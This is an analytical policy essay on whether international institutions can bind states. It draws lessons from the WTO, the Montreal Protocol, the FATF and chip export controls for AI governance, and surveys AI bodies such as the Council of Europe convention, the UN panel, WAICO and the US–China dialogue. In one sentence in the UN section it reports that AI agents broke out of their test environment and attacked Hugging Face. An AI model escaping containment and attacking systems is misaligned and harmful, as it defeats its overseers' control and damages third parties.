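Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei reached a very different answer in *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly* (2007). They took into account that trade between two countries also depends on the barriers each has with everybody else, and they separated members that had cut their tariffs from those that had not. Many developing countries joined GATT without giving up much protection, and the negotiating rounds largely left out farming and textiles. Subramanian and Wei estimated that the regime had increased world trade by about 120 percent, but the gains went mainly to industrial countries, and sectors that had not liberalised did not benefit.

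Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz (2007), in *Institutions in International Relations*, argued that Rose had wrongly counted many participants in GATT as outsiders. These were colonies, newly independent states and provisional members that had rights and duties under the agreement although they had not formally joined. Counting them as outsiders can make the benefit of membership look smaller than it is. If participants trade 140 units each and outsiders 100, for example, participants trade 40 percent more. But if half of the countries counted as outsiders are actually participants, that group's average rises to 120 and the apparent benefit falls to 17 percent. After reclassifying these countries, Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz found that the regime had substantially increased trade.

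The researchers therefore disagree partly about what the question means. Rose measured how formal membership affected trade between the average pair of countries, whereas Subramanian and Wei looked for effects where governments had made real concessions. Their result fits Downs and colleagues' argument about depth, since members that promised little changed little. None of the three studies fully removes the selection effect. Still, the evidence that reciprocal tariff cuts increase trade is much stronger than the evidence that membership alone does.

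### Judges without a quorum

The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case, and appointing one requires every WTO member's consent. The United States argued that the judges had overstepped their mandate and blocked new appointments, leaving only one judge by December 2019. Kanth (2026), in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*, reports that on 23 June 2026 the United States blocked, for the 98th time, a proposal by 130 WTO members to fill the vacancies.

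A government that loses a case can now appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear the appeal, so the ruling never takes effect. The United States did this in February 2026, after a panel ruled on a Chinese complaint about American tax credits. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States filed the appeal at the same meeting where it blocked the appointment of new judges for the 95th time. Losing governments have thus recovered much of the veto they had under GATT.

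Since 2020, a group of WTO members that includes the European Union, China and Brazil has sent its appeals to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body. BusinessEurope's *14th WTO Ministerial fails to deliver key business priorities* (2026) notes that more countries joined in March 2026. The WTO reports that Colombia lost a case under this arrangement over duties on European frozen fries and has since told the other members that it has changed its procedures. The United States has not joined, so it can still block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

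Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a "myth" that the dispute system no longer functions. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases despite the paralysis. That is about 8 a year, compared with about 24 a year in the WTO's first 25 years. The drop is more likely because many governments see less point in bringing complaints than because they have fewer of them.

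Parts of the system still work, even against the United States. In a dispute over American duties on Spanish olives, the European Union put the harm at $33.5 million a year and the United States put it at no more than $6.15 million, according to the US trade representative's *U.S. Opening Statement at the Meeting of the Arbitrator with the Parties* (2025). The European Union eventually received permission to retaliate by up to $13.64 million. The United States argued its case in the arbitration even though it rejects the judges' authority over its security policy.

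### The American tariffs and the rules that remain

The tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025 were a far larger breach. They put 10 percent on all imports and more on about 60 countries, disregarding both American bindings and MFN treatment. News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026) reports that more than 20 trading partners responded by opening their markets or making deals. China retaliated, and within weeks it and the United States were charging each other more than 100 percent, until they agreed to a truce in May. Most smaller economies did not retaliate because they had more to lose from a fight than the United States did.

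American courts did more than the WTO to restrain the tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorise them. Hours later he imposed a 10 percent tariff under another law, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days, according to Anadolu's *Why Trump’s temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next* (2026). In May a trade court ruled against these tariffs too, but it gave relief only to the state of Washington and two small businesses, according to Mondaq's *Latest Tariffs Struck Down By Court Of International Trade* (2026). The tariffs expired on 24 July. The courts were interpreting American statutes, not WTO commitments, so the president could start again under a third law.

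He has done so. On 25 November the administration proposed tariffs on 14 economies that it accuses of overproducing factory goods. The main rates range from 15 to 35 percent, and the duties could cover about three-fifths of American imports, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026). The rates may change after public hearings, which begin on 25 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

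The WTO's members have been unable to agree on a response or on much else. Their ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 closed without an overall declaration, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). A long-standing promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions also lapsed. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the USTR blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension that the other 164 members accepted. The promise had still not been renewed in October, when another meeting ended without decisions, according to McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026). Sixty-six members have gone ahead with their own agreement on electronic commerce.

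Most trade nevertheless continues under the old rules. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook* (2026) estimates that 72 percent of world trade takes place on MFN terms, down from 80 percent in 2024. The WTO attributes part of the fall to greater use of preferential agreements, which its rules allow. The United States buys only about 13 percent of the world's traded goods, so if it abandoned equal treatment entirely and no other country copied it, the worldwide figure would fall by at most about 13 points. The 72 percent therefore shows that other members have mostly kept to the rules among themselves, but it is little evidence of whether the rules can restrain a country that wants to abandon them.

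Growth in trade is even weaker evidence. Addeh (2026) reports that trade in goods grew by 4.6 percent in 2025, nearly twice the WTO's forecast, and that AI-related goods such as semiconductors provided 42 percent of the growth. Companies were buying chips to build data centres, and would probably have bought them under a wide range of tariffs.

The basic trade rules have thus lasted better than adjudication. Exporters and importers have organised their business around predictable tariffs, so most governments have their own reasons to keep tariffs predictable. The Appellate Body, however, needed every member's consent, so the United States was able to disable it alone by withholding its own. The survival of the basic rules fits Keohane's expectation that a regime can outlast its founder's support, though less than two years have passed since the main break, and governments may become less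 restrained over time.

### What an AI safety agreement would lack

The meat dispute ended well for Canada and Mexico partly because the stakes were ordinary enough for arbitrators to put a price on the harm. In the olives case, the two sides' estimates differed by a factor of about five, and the arbitrators chose a figure between them. Suppose a prohibited training run creates some chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion if that chance is 0.1 percent, but $1 billion if it is 0.001 percent. Experts could easily disagree by this much, and arbitrators would have no record of past AI disasters to help them choose. The violator also could not repay anyone after the worst outcomes.

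Retaliation in kind is also more dangerous for AI than in trade. Canada could have taxed American wine at some cost to its own drinkers, and its wine producers would have welcomed the tax. A government that answers a prohibited training run with one of its own adds to the risk that the agreement was meant to reduce, and its own citizens share that risk. It would have to retaliate with something else, such as tariffs or a ban on chips, which would have no natural equivalence to the breach.

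Trade rules also have companies lobbying for them, such as the American meat companies that wanted the labels repealed. A safety limit, by contrast, benefits each member of the public a little, while its costs fall on a few wealthy companies with reason to oppose it. This could change if compliance were a condition for selling abroad, because companies with many foreign customers would then want their government to keep its certification, though companies that sell mainly at home or to their own armed forces would not.

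Finally, trade disputes are numerous and small. The meat award came to less than a tenth of one percent of American goods exports, and the parties went on trading. A government can lose such a case, comply and expect to win the next. Developers carry out few frontier training runs, and if a single run could give a decisive lead or cause a disaster, a ruling after seven years of hearings would come too late.

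These objections are much weaker for everyday AI rules. If a country refused foreign medical AI on the pretext of safety, exporters would notice, economists could estimate the lost sales and other governments could respond in proportion. The dispute would closely resemble the one over meat labels. Trade law is a reasonable model for agreements on testing methods, labels and product standards, though a poor one for a ceiling on development.

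### Market access as a penalty

A safety agreement could still use trade to punish violators without copying the rest of the regime. The International AI Organization would do this by closing members' markets to uncertified countries. The Montreal Protocol has used similar restrictions to protect the ozone layer since 1990, when its members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries and restricted imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators.

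In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these restrictions did much to make the treaty work. Without them, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold to those inside. The restrictions also made staying out more costly as more countries joined. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009.

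Other factors helped the restrictions work, so the protocol does not show what they would have achieved alone. Rich members paid for developing countries to switch, those countries had ten extra years to do it, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Scientists could also detect cheating by sampling the atmosphere, which would not reveal secret AI training runs. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of a banned chemical, later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions soon declined.

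The protocol's members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. With AI, customs officers would face this problem in almost every shipment. Trager and colleagues want members to prohibit goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries, but an inspector who opens a car cannot tell which model helped to design it. A ban on access to the uncertified models themselves would be easier to apply, but it would be a smaller penalty because it would not affect most of the country's exports.

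Trager and colleagues also take the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model. The G7 created it in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and it now also covers terrorist financing. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but it publishes a list of countries with serious deficiencies, which banks and investors treat as riskier. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF required. The effect depended on how closely a country was tied to international markets. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average.

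Morse's study is good evidence that a small organisation can get governments to change their laws without inspectors or sanctions of its own. Banks penalise listed countries because they want to avoid risk, so no government has to volunteer to do it. A listed country also knows how to get off the list. Pakistan, which was on it from 2018 to 2022, had to complete 34 steps. But it is easier to verify that a law has been passed than that it is being enforced, and criminalising terrorist financing rarely requires a government to give up anything it values.

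The FATF has had much less success with determined or powerful states. Iran and North Korea have stayed on its blacklist for years. A 2016 assessment found serious gaps in American rules on who owns companies, yet the United States never appeared on the list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine repeatedly asked it to. An AI body that worked the same way might be able to discipline countries that host data centres for foreign companies but have far less influence over the countries whose companies build the models.

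### Could exclusion bind a country with its own chips and models?

American export controls are the closest thing to a test. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The controls hurt Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. But restricted chips still reached China through smuggling, and Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the rules. DeepSeek reported using about 2,000 of these weaker chips to train a model that rivalled leading American ones. Huawei linked larger numbers of its own less powerful chips to make up for their lower individual speed.

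A penalty that encourages substitutes weakens over time. Suppose a country gains 5 points a year from a breach and loses 10 points in the first year from exclusion. If the loss stayed at 10, the country would lose 100 points over ten years and gain only 50, so it would comply. If new domestic suppliers reduced the loss by 30 percent each year, the loss would fall below 5 points by the third year and total about 32 over the decade. That is less than the 50 points gained, so the country would be better off breaching. The threat works best on a government that cannot wait for domestic suppliers to develop, or has no prospect of developing them.

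A large country can also retaliate when it is excluded. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons manufacturers need and that are mostly refined in China. That autumn the American and Chinese governments agreed to suspend some of their newest restrictions for a year, including a wider American export rule. Nvidia also pressed the United States to relax its controls because it wanted its Chinese customers back, and in December 2025 Trump said he would allow it to sell them a more powerful chip in return for a share of the revenue. In the meat dispute, exporters in the violating country had lobbied for compliance, whereas Nvidia lobbied the country imposing the penalty to relax it.

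But the chip controls do not test the penalty that an AI body would use. Washington wanted to slow China's development, and China could not have regained access by adopting a safety standard. A country that could end its exclusion by complying might prefer that to building its own chip industry. The controls do show that exclusion can do real harm to a major power for several years, and that such a power will work hard to escape it.

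Withholding access to models is a more precise sanction than withholding chips. A buyer keeps the chips it already has, but a supplier can immediately cut off a model that runs on the supplier's servers, and restore access just as quickly if the customer's government complies. The 2026 suspension of foreign access to some American models made this risk obvious to users abroad. Each suspension gives them a reason to prefer a domestic model, or an open-weight one that nobody can switch off, even if it is somewhat worse. An international body that often used this threat would therefore weaken it, and the threat would have little effect from the start on a country with comparable models of its own.

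Exclusion would be strongest if every supplier took part, which at present requires Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate. The American tariffs proposed in November 2026 would apply to the three Asian suppliers and the whole European Union, though the proposal includes exemptions for chips needed for AI.

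## How AI bodies have fared so far

None of the international AI bodies that existed by December 2026 is known to have the power to close a market to a country or send inspectors into a data centre. Most of them are less than three years old, so their survival so far is weak evidence that they will last. A body with a 2 percent chance of ending each year has a 96 percent chance of surviving its first two years, and even with a 10 percent chance of ending each year, it would have an 81 percent chance. The bodies' founding terms are more informative, because they show what states have been willing to accept.

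### A convention not yet in force

The Council of Europe (2024), a group of 46 states best known for its human rights court, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Parties must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address AI risks from other companies, but can choose how. The treaty leaves out national defence and most research and development, so it would not cover a military project or, in most cases, a frontier model still in training. It also lets parties exempt activities that protect national security.

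The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May. The convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed had to come from members. The convention could not take effect before February 2027.

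Ratification of the AI convention has not been unusually slow. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime needed the same number of ratifications and took two years and seven months to enter into force. The AI convention would match that pace if it took effect in April 2027. More than 70 countries have since joined the cybercrime convention.

Once it does, each party will have to report on its own conduct within two years and regularly after that. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and a party can leave on three months' notice. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which it had already passed in 2024, so this part of the treaty has almost no depth for the EU. It might make the AI Act harder to weaken later. However, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that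 the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. The convention sets no timetable that this delay could violate. Norway went further than the EU and declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private companies.

### Expertise and talks at the United Nations

A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments discuss policy. Neither can bind a state. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 UN members. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption.

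The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that a body offering access and training would find members more easily than one imposing limits.

The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva. They declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel has since shown that it can work fairly quickly. In September it published a brief on OpenAI agents that had broken out of their test environment in July and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But OpenAI and outside investigators had already published accounts of the incident, so the brief does not show whether the panel could get evidence that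 a company wanted to hide.

Both bodies could soon lapse. According to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, the panel has a three-year remit and the dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

### The network of AI safety institutes changes its name

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. They agreed to share methods and test AI models together. Each government pays for its own institute and can leave the network.

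Within about a year, two of the institutes and then the network itself dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped bias and free speech from its work. In June the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose tasks include resisting foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome for American companies. In December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

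Under Krasner's test, a regime survives new procedures but not new principles. The network is a borderline case because its members still develop and run tests, but the United States, its most powerful member, now justifies testing mainly by security and innovation. This narrower aim may have helped the network last by keeping the United States in it while the country was leaving many other bodies.

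The tests depend on the companies' consent. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It had already reached such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order in June invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release, but explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. American officials get useful information from these arrangements, but other governments cannot use them to check what an American company is doing.

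### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

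Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July. By November there were 38 signatories, according to Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman. The United States has not signed.

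Countries that sign the agreement must still ratify or accept it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and Guo said China was the first country to do so. Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, reported on 18 November that Russia had accepted it too. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to Russia.

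The organisation's published aims are broad and undemanding. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The Kazakh news site Zakon.kz adds that the organisation will deal only with civilian AI. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South. The Chinese, Russian and Kazakh accounts do not include how members will vote, what they will pay or how they can leave. Those terms will determine how much control China has and whether the organisation could keep working if China lost interest.

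The fullest attempt to place WAICO among its rivals dates from before the signing. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI instruments and institutions. They gave each up to five points for machinery, one each for a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored its priorities with the formula

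orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety),

where each term is 0, 0.5 or 1. The index can run from −2 to 3. WAICO scored 2, the UN bodies 0 and the Council of Europe convention −1.5. Guey and colleagues concluded that no established global institution combined membership open to any state, no test of political values and an agenda centred on development.

WAICO got only one of the five points for machinery in June. The signed agreement and the list of founding members should bring it to at least two. But the score is a poor guide to whether an institution works. The Council of Europe convention received four points and counted as operating, although it was not in force. The researchers also based the scores on their own judgement of public documents, and had not yet tested whether other people would score the documents the same way.

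The signatures give early evidence on three predictions by Guey and colleagues. They expected mostly developing countries to join, and mostly developing countries have. They expected no political condition for membership, and one seems unlikely given that both Brazil and Iran have signed. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies whose founders stressed shared democratic values. Brazil and Serbia, however, belong to both. The signatures don't show whether members would follow a WAICO rule that went against their interests.

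WAICO could still last a long time. China has reasons to fund a large secretariat in Shanghai, and organisations with more than 50 staff have seldom closed. But it could keep meeting long after it has stopped doing its job, as Gray found some trade organisations do.

### Calls for a stronger body

Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reports that 22 signatories, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission, called for more demanding measures in September 2026. They asked companies to accept compulsory testing before release and let qualified outsiders evaluate their models. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI passes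 certain levels of capability.

The signatories compared this institution to the IAEA, but they did not ask for AI development to slow down. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president and one of the organisers, argued that some safety barrier would also benefit the United States and China. Neither country signed, nor did Britain, France or Italy. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, which leaves at most about 10 percent for the 22 signatories combined.

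A government also gives up very little by promising to explore an institution, especially if its country has few frontier developers to regulate. The request for compulsory testing could matter more, because the European signatories could require it for models sold in the EU without waiting for the United States or China. This would be a small version of the market access penalty in the IAIO proposal, with the same weakness against a country that could do without European customers.

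In November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to set up AI safeguards within a year. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he called for a framework for managing AI risks that includes all countries. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. States can found an organisation in a year if it requires little of them, as WAICO's signing showed. But negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the kind of inspections that a serious limit on AI might need.

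### What Washington and Beijing accept

On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump also rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

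The United States still cooperates with other countries on AI. Its Pax Silica initiative has brought together 24 signatories to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and AI technology. In June 2026 it also got 34 other countries to sign a statement in favour of AI-led growth. It appears to accept agreements when it can choose the partners and the terms do not restrict its companies.

China says it wants global governance, with the UN at the centre, respect for each state's sovereignty and more help for developing countries. Guterres attended the signing of the WAICO agreement and, according to KBC, called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. China's position is much more favourable to international institutions than the American one. But none of WAICO's published functions would let foreigners inspect a Chinese laboratory, and China did not sign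 the September call for a body that might do so. The two governments disagree about who should write the rules, but neither has agreed to let an international body verify what its own developers do.

### The agreement between Trump and Xi

Direct talks between the United States and China produced something narrower. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI, which it called "super intelligence", and a channel for discussing serious incidents. The next meeting of the dialogue was due by November. These terms come from an American fact sheet, and China's statement called the talks an AI dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

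An incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, the US government could explain what had happened before China retaliated. But this would help only if the Chinese government believed the explanation, and the channel gives it no way to check.

The two leaders met again in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published accounts of an agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions but has no public wording, so nobody can say what would violate it. Even an officer who approves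 a list of targets after looking at it for ten seconds could count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomed the understanding but told VOA that, without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

### How little the terms require

| Body | What it requires | Members and absentees | Who checks | Who pays | How a state leaves |
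|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Respect for rights in public uses of AI; some response to risks from companies | 21 signatories, one ratification; China and Russia absent | Parties report on themselves | The Council of Europe, with contributions from outside parties | Three months' notice |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nothing binding | Open to all UN members | Nothing to check | The UN provides staff | It stays away |
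| Network of AI institutes | Shared methods and joint tests | Nine countries and the EU; China absent | Voluntary tests | Each government funds its own institute | It stops taking part |
| WAICO | Cooperation on standards, access and open-source AI | 38 signatories; United States absent | No inspections among its published functions | Not in the official accounts | Not in the official accounts |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Meetings and contact about serious incidents | Two states | Each side's own intelligence | Each side | It stops answering |

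Almost any government could meet these terms without changing its plans, so good compliance would not show that the bodies had influenced anyone. Some countries have joined arrangements on both sides of the divide. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July, and Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention. Joining both sides would be much harder if either required members to give up the other's technology.

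An expert panel or a standards body can do its job without requiring sacrifices from its members, and more countries will join if it requires none. Low depth becomes a problem when people cite wide membership as evidence that the same states would accept limits on frontier AI.

### Whether shallow bodies can deepen

Defenders of these bodies can reply that many strict agreements started out weak, as the ozone regime did. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is a closer precedent for the US–China channel, and at first it was only a means of communication. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised event that might involve a nuclear detonation, and in 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.

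These examples show that deepening is possible, but people remember them because they deepened. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate after more than fifty years. The ozone regime deepened as chemical companies developed substitutes, and the notification agreements did not require either superpower to give up a weapon. If Downs and colleagues are right, an AI body that moved from discussion to real limits would also need stronger enforcement than any present body has.

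Several developments would be better evidence of deepening than another summit or a longer list of members:

- **The Council of Europe convention:** a party changes a law or stops using an AI system because of the convention, and its earlier plans show that it would not otherwise have done so.
- **The UN bodies:** governments renew the dialogue after May 2027, or give the panel a right to see unpublished incident reports.
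- **The AI institutes:** members make joint tests a condition of release and publish results that embarrass a company from their own country.
- **WAICO:** members adopt a standard that requires Chinese developers to change their products, and China enforces it.
- **The September call:** signatories make independent testing compulsory in their own markets and put money and staff into designing the new institution.
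- **The US–China channel:** the two governments publish a list of incidents they must report and a deadline for reporting them.

Even with a written list, each government could still keep quiet. The most convincing sign would be one government reporting a serious failure by its own developers before the other discovered it.
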